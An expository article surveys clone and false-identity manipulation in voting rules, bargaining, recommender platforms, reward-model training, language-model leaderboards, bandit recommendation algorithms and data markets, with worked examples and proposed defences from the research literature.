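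Aziz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (Rey and Rothe, 2013) later placed the problem in an even harder class for the Shapley–Shubik index. This difficulty offers little practical protection. When Aziz and colleagues generated random games and tried every split into two whole numbers, they found a profitable one in more than 92% of games under either index. But most splits were harmful, and under the Shapley–Shubik index fewer than 40% were profitable, so someone who splits without doing the calculation will probably lose by it.

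These gains and losses are in measured power. If the largest member's two accounts always vote together, they still supply two votes, and the same proposals pass. The index changes because it treats the accounts as separate members who might join at different times. The change matters if an organisation uses the index to divide money or committee seats, as some proposals for sharing the proceeds of joint work would do, or if other members negotiate with the accounts separately.

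### An extra seat at the bargaining table

A second identity can be most valuable in negotiation, because each party whose consent is needed can demand a share in return. If two equally placed parties must agree on how to divide a sum, a natural outcome is half each. If one of them appears as two separate bargainers, three bargainers must agree, and an equal division gives the party with two identities 2/3 of the sum instead of 1/2.

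The economist John Harsanyi described the reverse of this in 1977 as the joint-bargaining paradox. Two people who bargain separately against a third get 2/3 of the total between them, but only 1/2 if they bargain as one. Uniting weakens their position, contrary to what people usually expect, because it leaves them with one veto instead of two.

One response is to let a group keep as many opportunities to speak as it has members. Vidal-Puga (2012), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the “right to talk” in bargaining among coalitions*, models a negotiation in which all individuals have the same chance to make proposals, whether or not they belong to a group. Larger groups then carry more weight, and the penalty for uniting, known as the Harsanyi paradox, disappears in convex games, where a newcomer adds at least as much to a large group as to any smaller group within it. But a single party could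 gain weight by claiming to be a group of two, so someone would still have to check that both members exist.

The gain also depends on what the other side believes. A negotiator who knows that both opponents represent the same principal can treat them as one party and offer half the sum for a single agreement.

### Separate accounts for separate tastes

Many people divide their preferences among accounts without wanting to outvote anyone. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 people different descriptions of a music player's algorithm and studied how they used the player. Participants told that it mainly tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that it mainly tracked listening time. The participants were adapting their behaviour to what they thought the system would learn from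 it.

The researchers also asked participants whether they did anything similar on the platforms they used. ChatGPT classified the written answers in ten separate sessions, and on average it labelled 47% as clear strategic behaviour. The standard deviation was 19 percentage points, so this figure is rough, and the sample did not represent the general population. Some participants kept different accounts for different moods. One had many YouTube accounts so that links from friends would not affect the recommendations. Others used private browsing for the same purpose. Cen and colleagues do not say how many people kept several accounts.

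Accounts that divide one person's preferences are sybil accounts if the platform takes them for separate people, but their input may be more honest than input from someone with a single account. A person with one account for cooking and another for comedy can react sincerely in both. By contrast, one YouTube user liked videos they disliked, and disliked videos they enjoyed, to stop the platform from predicting their taste too narrowly.

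The effect on other users depends on how the platform counts likes. If it adds them up, someone who likes each video only once has the same influence with two accounts as with one. If it scales every account to the same length, her second account gives her extra weight, as Leo's did, even if she doesn't want it. The platform could avoid this by offering several profiles within one account, each with its own feed, and giving them one person's weight in total.

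Such an offer would also help to distinguish the two motives. Someone who only wants to keep her tastes apart loses nothing if the platform counts her profiles as one person, but someone who opened the accounts to promote a video loses the whole benefit. The second case can reasonably be called manipulation because the plan works only if the platform mistakes one person for several. But refusing to link accounts does not prove bad intent. Some people keep a second account because they don't want the platform, or anyone else, to know it is theirs.

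## What happens when the options are copied instead of the voters?

Someone who can open only one account may still be able to change a result by entering an option twice, which is often easier than inventing a voter. When a club votes on drafts of its rules, a member can change an adjective in one draft and submit it as another. A developer can enter a slightly retuned version of an AI model in a public ranking. Checks on voters don't help, because every ballot still comes from a real, separate person.

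In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman defined such copies using only the ballots. A group of options is a clone set if no voter ranks an outside option between any of them. Voters may disagree about the order within the group. Two options can therefore be clones without looking alike, and a copied text isn't a clone if even one voter ranks something else between it and the original. A rule has independence of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether some member of the set wins or whether any particular outside option wins. Tideman had seen the problem himself. According to Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, he recalled winning a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend.

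### Copies can hurt an option or help it

The Chinese restaurant lost the earlier vote because its two floors were listed as separate options, although 52% of the group preferred it. The two floors form a clone set because everyone ranks both of them above the Indian restaurant or both below it. Plurality counts only first-place votes, so supporters of a clone set split their votes among its members.

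The same thing can happen without any manipulation. In Oregon's 1934 election for governor, Peter Zimmerman ran as an independent after narrowly losing the Republican primary to Joe Dunne. Zimmerman received 95,519 votes and Dunne 86,923, together nearly 60% of the vote, but the Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677.

Under the Borda count, copies can have the opposite effect. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins by 3 points to 2. Someone then enters a slightly worse version of B, which all five voters rank just below B:

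| Voters | Ranking, best first | Points for A | Points for B | Points for the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, copy | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | B, copy, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B now wins by 7 points to 6. The copy gives B an extra point from all five voters, but gives A an extra point only from the three who rank A above it. More copies can overturn a much larger majority. If 90 voters prefer A and 10 prefer B, nine inferior copies of B are enough to elect B by 910 points to 900.

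The trick works only if voters agree that the copy is worse. In the small example, B and its copy share nine points, so if voters ranked the two in random order, each would average 4.5 points, against 6 for A. A visibly worse version of the option therefore serves a manipulator better than a perfect duplicate. Under plurality, the manipulator would do better to copy A and divide its supporters.

### Rules that treat clones as one option

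Berker and colleagues give an example that separates several rules. Suppose 12 club members are choosing among four drafts, and A1 and A2 are two versions of the same text:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 3 | A1, A2, B, C |
| 2 | A2, A1, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A2, A1 |
| 3 | C, A2, A1, B |

Without A2 on the ballot, draft A1 wins under plurality with five first-place votes, against four for B and three for C. When A2 is added, A1 keeps only three of its five votes, so B wins with four.

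Instant runoff undoes the division. It eliminates A2, which has the fewest first places, and passes its two votes to A1. A1 then has 5 votes, B has 4 and C has 3, as they would have without the copy. The rule eliminates C next, and A1 beats B by 8 to 4. In general, when the rule eliminates a clone, its votes pass to another member of the clone set as long as one remains.

Ranked pairs goes through the pairwise majorities from largest margin to smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. Without A2, the members prefer B to C by 9 to 3, A1 to B by 8 to 4, and C to A1 by 7 to 5. The rule keeps the first two majorities and discards the third, so A1 wins. When A2 is added, it beats A1 by 9 to 3 and, like A1, beats B by 8 to 4 and loses to C by 7 to 5. The rule discards C's victories over both A drafts because each would complete a cycle, so A2 wins.

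No voter ranks B or C between the original and its copy, so both have the same results against B and C. The copy repeats existing majorities but doesn't make any of them larger. A Borda score, by contrast, adds up an option's results against all its opponents, so each additional copy changes the total.

Ranked pairs does have trouble with ties, which clones make common because every clone has the same majority for or against any given outside option. Tideman's original version elects every option that wins under some way of ordering the ties. Zavist and Tideman showed in 1989 that this version is not independent of clones after all. They repaired it by using one fixed voter's ranking to settle ties, but the new version is not anonymous, meaning that it doesn't treat all voters alike.

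### Which of the clones should win?

Instant runoff elected A1 in the club's vote, although nine of the 12 members prefer A2. This does not violate independence of clones, which doesn't specify which clone should win. Berker and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why the main American parties still hold primaries before instant-runoff elections, even though running a second candidate should not hurt a party in those elections. Another possible reason is that candidates and voters don't believe that a second candidate is harmless. A candidate may withdraw to avoid being blamed for splitting the vote, even when the voting rule would have prevented a split.

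Laffond, Lainé and Laslier proposed a stricter requirement in 1996, called composition consistency. It compares the rule's ordinary result with the result of a procedure in two steps:

1. Replace each clone set with a single option and apply the rule.
2. Apply the rule again to the members of the winning set.

A rule is composition-consistent if the two results agree for every set of ballots and every way of grouping the options into clone sets. In the club's vote, instant runoff first chooses the A drafts over B and C, and then chooses A2 over A1. It elects A1 when applied directly, so it is not composition-consistent.

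Berker and colleagues prove that every composition-consistent rule is also independent of clones. The converse is false, and most of the rules known for resisting clones do not meet the stricter requirement:

| Rule | Independent of clones | Composition-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda count | no | no |
| Ranked pairs, any order of ties | no | no |
| Instant runoff | yes | no |
| Schulze's rule | yes | no |
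| Ranked pairs, every voter in turn settles ties and all resulting winners share the victory | yes | no |
| Ranked pairs, one fixed voter settles ties | yes | yes |

Schulze's rule, like ranked pairs, uses the sizes of pairwise majorities. Of the rules examined, only the last version of ranked pairs and one form of the "uncovered set" were composition-consistent, and the latter picks a single winner only when there is a Condorcet winner. So neither of these two rules is ideal for a group that wants to treat voters equally and end up with one choice.

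The researchers therefore devised a way to convert any neutral rule. An algorithm arranges the clone sets in a tree, with smaller sets inside larger ones. The rule chooses among the main branches, then among the branches of the winner, and continues until it reaches a single option or a tie. If the original rule is fast to compute, so is the converted one. The conversion preserves anonymity, the election of Condorcet winners, and the ability to produce a single winner. It also makes the protection easier to see, because the rule chooses between clone sets before it chooses within one.

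The conversion doesn't preserve participation. Converted plurality elects A2 in the club's vote, since the A drafts together beat B and C, and A2 then beats A1. Suppose a thirteenth member ranks the drafts A2, B, A1, C. Her ballot puts B between the two A drafts, so they are no longer clones, and the converted rule counts all four drafts separately. B wins with four first places against three for each of the others, whereas A2, her favourite, would have won if she hadn't voted. A supporter of B with one extra account could break up the clone set in the same way.

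### When the copies are only similar

If a guarantee depends on perfect clones, a single unusual ballot can mean it no longer applies, and large electorates contain many unusual ballots. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) studies pairs of options that most voters rank side by side. It uses two measures, α, the share of voters who put something between the two options, and β, the average number of options that voters put between them. These can differ greatly. If nine voters out of ten rank two options together and the tenth puts 98 others between them, α is 0.1 but β is 9.8.

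A rule fully withstands a pair of near-clones if removing either one leaves the result unchanged, except that the other takes its place if the removed one had won. No rule that follows the majority when there are two options can guarantee this for any α above zero, even if it withstands perfect clones. Suppose 50 voters rank three options A, B, C, another 50 rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them A, C, B. All but one of the 101 voters rank A and B next to each other. A beats each of the others by 51 to 50, but if A withdraws, C beats B by 51 to 50, so B doesn't take A's place.

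That requirement may be too strong, since the lone voter thinks much better of A than of B. A weaker one asks only that there be at least one of the two whose removal changes nothing. But with four or more options, instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule can all violate even this, however small α is. Delemazure's example for instant runoff, here with 405 voters, shows how a near-copy can help:

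| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 100 | A, B, C, D |
| 100 | B, A, C, D |
| 100 | D, A, B, C |
| 101 | C, D, A, B |
| 2 | A, D, B, C |
| 2 | B, D, A, C |

All but four voters rank A and B together. With both on the ballot, D has the fewest first places and goes out first, C goes out second, and A beats B. If B had never entered, two of those four ballots would have counted for D, putting it one vote ahead of C. C would then have gone out first, and D would have beaten A by 203 to 202. Removing A instead of B also makes D win.

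Both examples depend on margins of one vote, and several results suggest such failures are uncommon. With three options and a single winner, instant runoff meets the weaker requirement as long as α is at most one third, and ranked pairs and Schulze's rule always meet it. Most large elections have a Condorcet winner, and any rule that elects that winner meets the requirement in those elections, because at least one of the two similar options must lose, and removing that one leaves the Condorcet winner in place.

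Delemazure also looked at real rankings and found no perfect clones in 1,070 local elections in Scotland, even though parties often put up several candidates. On average, 24% of voters ranked someone between the two candidates in an election's closest pair. Of the pairs that at least 80% of voters ranked side by side, 99.4% came from the same party. Perfect clones were much more common in 2,581 small votes in which five people each ranked four statements that a language model had written to summarise the group's opinions. Clones appeared in 36.5% of these votes, about twice the rate in random rankings.

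For pairs that at least 80% of voters ranked together, but not all, he then checked how often each rule met the full requirement:

| Rule | Scottish elections | Votes on statements |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 94% | 85% |
| Ranked pairs | 94% | 83% |
| Borda count | 84% | 71% |
| Plurality | 84% | 73% |

So the rules that resist perfect clones also do better with imperfect ones, and they improve as the two options become more alike. This advantage is useful, but the Scottish figures have limits. Delemazure treated elections for several seats as if each had one winner, and used only the ballots that ranked every candidate. Also, nobody had entered the candidates to exploit the rule being tested. A manipulator who could estimate the margins would look for close contests where a near-copy could change the result.

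### Near-duplicate answers and reward models

Developers of language models also have to aggregate judgments about options that may be nearly identical. In a common training method, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, which scores every answer, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Here the annotators are the voters and the answers are the options.

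The standard approach assumes that an annotator prefers answer x to answer y with probability

e<sup>r(x)</sup> / (e<sup>r(x)</sup> + e<sup>r(y)</sup>),

where r(x) and r(y) are the rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half, and it rises towards 1 as x's lead grows. The developer looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, with a small penalty for extreme values. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show how closely the outcome follows each answer's average win rate, meaning its average share of victories over all the answers in the data. The estimated rewards put the answers in the same order as their average win rates do. That makes the method a relative of the Borda count, and it has the same weakness.

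Suppose the data contain three descriptions of Paris, about romance, art and food. Annotators prefer romance to food 80% of the time, art to romance 60% of the time, and art to food 55% of the time. Someone then adds a near-duplicate of the romance answer. If each answer counts as a draw with itself and with its duplicate, the averages are:

| Answer | Average win rate | With the duplicate | With the duplicate, shared weight |
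|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 56.7% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Art | 55.0% | 56.3% | 55.0% |
| Food | 38.3% | 33.8% | 38.3% |

Nobody's preferences have changed, but art overtakes romance because it now has two chances to beat a romantic description. This could not happen if one scale of rewards accounted for all the choices. Art beats romance 60% of the time and romance beats food 80% of the time, so on such a scale art would beat food about 86% of the time. It actually does so 55% of the time. The method therefore has to settle for rewards that fit the choices imperfectly, and the duplicate changes which rewards fit best.

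Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if a sufficiently similar answer can change the rewards only slightly. More exactly, for any set of answers and any tolerance δ there must be a distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one:

- changes the reward of every existing answer by at most δ, and
- gives the new answer a reward within δ of the one it resembles.

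The distance might be computed from numerical summaries of the two texts. The definition also assumes that the data show the true share of annotators who prefer each answer to each other one, so that any change in the rewards comes from the new answer and not from sampling error. It is stricter than independence of clones in one respect, because it protects every answer's score and not just the identity of the winner. The standard method does not satisfy the definition, because in the Paris example the shift in win rates would be just as large however close the duplicate was to the original.

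The proposed remedy is to give similar answers less weight. The method treats every possible answer as a point in a space, and weights each answer in the data by the fraction of that space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Suppose the space is a square with answers at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A new answer at (0.9, 1), near the third corner, gets a weight of about 0.395, but its neighbour's weight falls to 0.025. Together they have 0.42, not much more than the neighbour had alone, and the other two answers lose little. The method then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both answers. In the last column of the Paris table, the romance answer and its duplicate share the original's weight, and the averages return to their starting values.

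Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's opinion changes gradually as an answer changes. When the answers are spread evenly over the space, the weights are equal and the method gives the same rewards as the standard one.

The researchers tried both methods on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They also used the model to simulate three types of annotator with different interests. With the original data, the standard method gave romance the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-duplicate descriptions, it gave art the highest. The weighted method's rewards barely changed. They built this case to show that the problem can occur, and they say it isn't evidence of how often the problem occurs.

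The theory is hard to apply because it assumes many comparisons of every pair of answers, whereas a developer may generate each answer afresh and show it to one person. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers and comparing the groups. The weighting also favors unusual answers, so someone who wanted more influence over the result could submit answers unlike any others, which would take large shares of the space. Similarly, an account with unusual tastes can escape a system that discounts accounts for agreeing. Weighting also can't resolve real disagreement among annotators. Even with two annotators, two answers and unlimited data, no method can always recover the average of their true rewards from pairwise choices.

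### Why a new model changes the ratings of old ones

Chatbot Arena, a public website that compares language models, has long ranked them in a similar way. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two models and picks the better one. The site combines these choices into ratings of the kind that Arpad Elo devised for chess, in which a model rated R<sub>i</sub> should beat a model rated R<sub>j</sub> with probability

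1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>j</sub> − R<sub>i</sub>)/400</sup>).

This is the reward-model formula on a different scale, so copies affect the fitted ratings for the same reason. Suppose model A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time, perhaps because each is good at different things. If every pair meets equally often, all three have the same rating. B's developer then enters a second version that performs just like the first. This gives A a second opponent it usually beats and C a second opponent it usually loses to. The best-fitting ratings now put A about 35 points above B and C about 35 points below, so A and C are about 70 points apart even though neither has changed.

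Copied prompts can also distort the ratings. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can submit any prompt to Chatbot Arena any number of times, so someone could raise a model's score by repeating the kind of question it answers best. Even without manipulation, the ratings depend on what the site's visitors ask.

Deviation ratings avoid both problems by treating evaluation as a game. Two players each choose a model and a third chooses a task. Each of the first two receives the lead of their model over the other's on that task, and the third receives the size of the gap, which encourages the choice of tasks that separate the models. The method then looks for an equilibrium, in this case a set of probabilities for all combinations of choices under which no player could expect to gain by always making one particular choice instead. A model's rating is the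 expected change in payoff for a player who always switched to that model:

r(a′) = Σ σ(a) [G(a′, others' choices in a) − G(a)].

Here σ(a) is the probability of combination a and G is the player's payoff. Ratings are never above zero, because no switch brings a gain in equilibrium. A game may have many equilibria, so the method makes the largest expected change as small as possible, fixes it, and repeats this with the rest until every rating is fixed.

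An exact copy of a model adds no new possibilities to this calculation, because switching to the copy has the same effect as switching to the original. Any probability that the original had can be divided between the two. In the example with A, B and C, all three are rated zero and stay at zero when the second version of B is added. The same argument applies to copied tasks. A model that is at least as good as another in every situation is rated at least as high.

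Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to August 2024 results from LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro shared first place, each being strong on a different task, such as generating code or summarising text. Elo ratings, by contrast, were almost identical to simple averages. The tie fairly describes models with different strengths, but it does not help a customer who has to choose one, and some tasks may well matter more to that customer than their weight in the equilibrium reflects.

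The guarantee also assumes that the evaluator already knows how well each model does. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, tested what happens while an evaluator is still collecting results. They simulated eight agents and 50 tasks. At each step, an algorithm chose a task and two agents, received noisy scores, and updated its ranking. They then added eight clones of randomly chosen agents, each ranked directly above or below its original on every task, with slightly different scores. They still judged each algorithm only on how well it ranked the original eight.

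The table gives the error in finding and ordering the best three agents, averaged over 10,000 steps, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible:

| Method | Eight agents | With eight clones added |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all scores | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| Ranked pairs | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.178 |

Nash averaging, an older method that derives ratings from an equilibrium, is unaffected by clones in theory. It had the largest error in both settings, mainly because its equilibrium concentrates on tasks where agents do badly, and these tasks can be unrepresentative. The error nearly doubled for ranked pairs and for Elo, which has no protection against clones.

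Having fewer comparisons per pair may account for much of the increase. Sixteen agents form 120 pairs and eight form 28, so the same total number of comparisons gives each pair less than a quarter as many on average. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the problems extra entrants cause than about manipulation, particularly since Lanctot and colleagues chose the clones at random and did not test deviation ratings. Averaging, the best method in the table, did very badly on real results from Atari games, while Elo was fairly accurate. An evaluator who can run only a few comparisons may reasonably prefer Elo, but should watch for families of similar models.

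### Publishing the best of many variants

A developer can also benefit from having similar models without affecting how they are rated. Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Chatbot Arena had let a few developers test many variants privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. The arena's operators replied that they invite every developer to submit models for testing, and that the process is not made unfair when one developer chooses to submit more than another.

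The advantage here comes from selecting the variant with the highest rating. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and chance typically moves each measured rating by 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. A clone-invariant rating wouldn't prevent this, because the error is in the results used to calculate it. The same error would arise even if the variants were never compared with one another and the public saw only one of them.

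The arena could remove that part of the gain by discarding the votes that led to the choice and scoring the chosen variant only on fresh ones. If the variants really differ, the developer would still benefit from having found the one that the arena's visitors like best. That is a legitimate way to improve a product, though visitors' tastes may not match those of other users. Equal access, which the operators emphasise in their reply, would not make the published scores accurate, because if every developer tested 27 variants, all their scores would be too high. Even with equal access, a developer who could afford to test only one variant would be at a disadvantage.

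Private variants can also cause a clone effect. If the arena includes the variants' contests when it fits everyone's ratings, those contests can change the ratings of other developers' models, as the second version of B did for A and C. The arena could prevent this by leaving those contests out, but the developer could still publish the luckiest of the 27 variants.

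## Can copying an item win it more exposure?

A voting rule that is independent of clones gives an option no advantage for having copies, but it relies on opinions that voters already hold. A recommender often has no information about a new item, so it must show the item to find out whether people like it. These trial showings are valuable to whoever supplied the item.

Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and has to divide the plays between those that have paid well so far and those that may turn out to be better. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) lists choosing which content a website displays among the modern uses of bandit algorithms. *Enhancing Prediction Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a publisher's team tested several of these algorithms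 for recommending articles, and that the upper confidence bound was one of the two most effective.

### Why a copy gets a trial of its own

The standard version of this method, UCB1, works as follows:

1. Show every item once.
2. Give each item a score equal to its average reward so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t counts all showings and n counts showings of that item.
3. Show the item with the highest score, record whether the visitor clicked, and return to step 2.

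The bonus is large for items that the site has rarely shown, because their averages are unreliable. Suppose a film site has shown two films 1,000 times in all:

| Film | Showings | Click rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| B | 100 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The site shows B next, although A has done better so far. Now B's supplier lists the film again under another title. The new listing has no record, so the algorithm gives it a very large bonus. Its score falls to B's level only after about 100 showings, which give the site information it already had about the film.

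Copying an item can win it more exposure if a site divides trial showings equally among listings. Suppose two suppliers have one film each and the site has 1,000 showings to divide, so each film gets 500. If one supplier lists its film nine times, there are ten listings with 100 showings each, and that supplier gets 900. If visitors click on its film 5% of the time and on the other film 10% of the time, the supplier's clicks rise from 25 to 45, while the total for both films falls from 75 to 55.

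### How many copies should a supplier make?

*Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (Shin, Lee and Ok, 2021) treats copying as a game between suppliers. Each supplier has a set of original items and decides, before the site starts, how many times to list each one, if at all. A copy has the same chance of a click as the original, and the supplier receives a fixed share of the reward whenever the site shows one of its listings. The site can identify who owns each listing but not which listings are copies.

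Under UCB1, every supplier can gain by adding copies, whatever the others do and however many copies it already has. It doesn't need to know which of its items are good, because it can copy its whole catalogue. In simulations with five suppliers, the one with the worst item gained most from copying, and its revenue rose almost in proportion to the number of copies. The supplier with the best item gained less, because the algorithm would eventually have shown that item most of the time anyway.

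Regret measures the damage to the site as the expected reward lost by not always showing the best item. A good algorithm keeps regret growing more slowly than the number of showings T, so the loss per showing approaches zero. UCB1 normally achieves this because it shows each inferior item only on the order of ln T times. But with on the order of T/ln T inferior listings, these trials take up a fixed share of all showings, and the loss per showing does not approach zero.

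A site could look for duplicates and remove them, but Shin and colleagues point out that detection can be expensive and make mistakes. It could also choose a supplier at random each time and then pick one of that supplier's items. Suppliers would then gain nothing by copying, but bad suppliers would get as much exposure as good ones forever. In the simulation, the five suppliers' items had click rates of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Choosing among them at random would lose an average of 0.2 clicks per showing compared with always showing the best item, or 200,000 clicks in a million showings.

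### Choosing the supplier first

H-UCB, the hierarchical method of Shin and colleagues, applies the confidence-bound idea first to suppliers and then to listings. It scores each supplier by the average reward from all its listings plus a bonus that depends on how often the site has chosen that supplier. It then runs UCB1 only on the listings of the supplier with the highest score.

Copies therefore split the showings that the supplier would have had anyway. In the example with 1,000 trials, the supplier with nine listings gets 500 showings, about 56 each. If a supplier has several different items, copies also make it harder for the site to find the best one, which can lower the supplier's average and reduce its future showings.

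Shin and colleagues prove that no supplier gains by copying under H-UCB. If each supplier knows which of its items is best, its best strategy is to list only that one, and the site's regret is then at most

Σ (8/Δ<sub>i</sub>) ln T + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δ<sub>i</sub>,

where Δ<sub>i</sub> is the gap between the best item on the site and supplier i's best item, and the first sum leaves out suppliers with no gap. For the five suppliers in the simulation, this comes to about 2,300 clicks in a million showings. The bound grows with the number of suppliers, not the number of items they own.

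The guarantee removes the gain from copying but doesn't always penalize it. A supplier with a single item does equally well with one listing or a hundred. Shin and colleagues suggest charging a small fee for each listing, which would make one listing the better choice.

The method also discourages variety, because an informed supplier lists only one item. That suits the model, where one item is best for every visitor, but it doesn't suit a film site whose visitors have different tastes. Shin and colleagues hope to extend their results to algorithms that take the visitor into account.

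### Suppliers who copy anyway

Some suppliers may copy items out of habit or because they misunderstand the algorithm. This can hurt the site badly if the best supplier does this. H-UCB gives a supplier few trials until its average looks promising, and those trials may all go to copies of its worst items.

A second version, RH-UCB, considers only a random sample of each supplier's listings, with a size limit proportional to ln T. It also tries each supplier more often, on the order of √T ln T times instead of ln T. If copies of a supplier's best item make up at least some fixed share of its listings, the sample is likely to include that item, and regret grows like √T ln T however many copies there are. A bound that holds for all click rates, including cases where the best items are almost equally good, grows like T<sup>3/4</sup> ln T, compared with √T for the best algorithms when nobody copies.

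In one simulation, each of five suppliers had one good item and two poor ones. The three weaker suppliers listed every item 1,000 times, and the two stronger ones listed their good item ten times and each poor item 100 times. RH-UCB found the best item, while H-UCB's losses grew almost in proportion to the number of showings. But when the best supplier did not copy, H-UCB lost less than RH-UCB, even though all the others had made 1,000 copies, so RH-UCB's extra trials are worthwhile only if good suppliers also make many copies.

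### When suppliers don't know which item is best

A film distributor rarely knows in advance which of its films people will click on. Shin, Lee and Ok guessed that their method would also deter suppliers who are unsure of their items' quality from copying them. *Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents* (Shin, Esmaeili and Hajiaghayi, 2023) proved that it does not always do so.

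Their counterexample has a supplier with two items, each equally likely to get a click every time or never. If both are good or both are bad, a copy changes nothing. If one is good and one is bad, the supplier is as likely to copy the good one as the bad one. Running UCB1 on this supplier's listings alone gives these results:

| Listings | Clicks in 7 showings | Clicks in 9 showings |
|---|---|---|
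| Good, bad | 5 | 7 |
| Good, good, bad | 6 | 8 |
| Good, bad, bad | 5 | 5 |
| Average with one copy | 5.5 | 6.5 |

With seven showings, copying a randomly chosen item raises the supplier's expected clicks. Without a copy, the algorithm returns to the bad item on the seventh showing. Copying the good item delays this return. If the supplier copies the bad item instead, the algorithm shows both bad listings at the start and doesn't return to them until the eighth and ninth showings. With nine showings, copying therefore lowers expected clicks.

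H-UCB has the same weakness because it uses UCB1 to choose among a supplier's items. The theorem establishes only that such cases exist for any number of suppliers, and this case requires the supplier to know when the site will stop. The problem is much smaller than the unlimited gain under plain UCB1, but it disproves the general claim.

The proposed solution is an explore-then-commit algorithm, which shows every item a fixed number of times and from then on shows only the one with the best average. The hierarchical version first tries all suppliers equally and commits to the best one. It then discards the data it collected on that supplier's items and tests them afresh. If the trials are long enough, no supplier gains by copying, and uncertain suppliers have a reason to list every item they own.

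This protection requires many trial showings, and its proof assumes that quality takes only discrete values and that the site knows the smallest gap between them. With a gap of 0.1, a million showings and up to three items per supplier, the method needs about 26,000 trial showings for each supplier. Five suppliers would use up 13% of all showings before the site committed to one. The regret bound grows like √(T ln T), close to that of RH-UCB and far above the logarithmic bound for H-UCB. It is not known whether an algorithm that keeps adapting could also deter uncertain suppliers.

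### One supplier under several names

All the hierarchical methods assume that each supplier has one name. If the supplier with nine listings registers under nine names, with one listing each, the site counts ten suppliers and tries each equally often, so that supplier again gets 900 of the 1,000 trials.

Shin, Lee and Ok expect creating extra supplier accounts to be harder than copying an item, because a supplier may need a bank account or a social security number to register. The defence therefore depends on how well the platform checks who is behind each account. Grouping by supplier also gives honest suppliers a reason to use several names. If each supplier gets 500 trials, a distributor with 50 different films has only ten for each, while a rival with one film gets all 500 for it. The distributor could remove this disadvantage by registering each film under its own company.

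Suppliers might also restart an item's trial by deleting the item and listing it again as new. Shin, Lee and Ok note that this could happen on a site where suppliers arrive over time, which breaks the assumption that suppliers make their listings once, at the start.

### Selling the same data twice

Markets for training data face a similar problem, with money in place of exposure. A buyer pays for a more accurate model, and the market divides the payment among the sellers whose data went into it. According to *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024), many designs use the Shapley value, which pays each seller the average value its data adds across all the orders in which sellers could join. The Shapley–Shubik index applies the same idea to votes.

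*A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives the example of two sellers, A and B, with identical data. Whichever joins first adds all the value, and each comes first in half of the possible orders, so each receives half. If A lists its data twice, one of its listings comes first in two thirds of the orders, so A receives two thirds. With nine listings, A would receive 90%, the same share as the supplier in the example with 1,000 trials.

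The paper proposes to reduce each payment according to how similar the data are to everything else on sale. It multiplies the Shapley value by e<sup>−λs</sup>, where s is the sum of the similarities to all other listings and an identical listing counts as 1. With λ = ln 2, each identical listing halves the payment:

| Method | A | B | Not paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, no copies | 50% | 50% | 0% |
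| Shapley value, A copies once | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| With the correction, no copies | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| With the correction, A copies once | 17% | 8% | 75% |

A now loses by copying, but half the money goes unpaid even when both sellers are honest. A's copying also cuts B's payment by two thirds, so a seller willing to accept a smaller loss could use copies to drive out a rival.

If sellers are anonymous, no method can pay out all the money and also make copying unprofitable. As with anonymous votes, there is no way to tell whether three identical listings come from three sellers or from two, one of whom has listed a copy. If the market treats the listings alike and pays out everything, the seller who copied gets two thirds of the money instead of half.

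In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (2020), Han, Wooldridge and colleagues studied markets where data add less value the more data there already are. They prove that under the Shapley value a seller never loses by making one copy, as long as the copy adds nothing to the original. In their example, a seller's data add 3 when no other seller has joined, 2 on average when one has, and 1 when both have. The Shapley value weights these cases equally and pays 2. If the seller makes a copy, one of the two listings is more likely to join early, when it adds most, so the seller's total payment rises to 7/3. The Banzhaf value, which weights every group of other sellers equally, pays 2 with no copies or one, and 1.5 with two. However, Banzhaf payments need not add up to the revenue.

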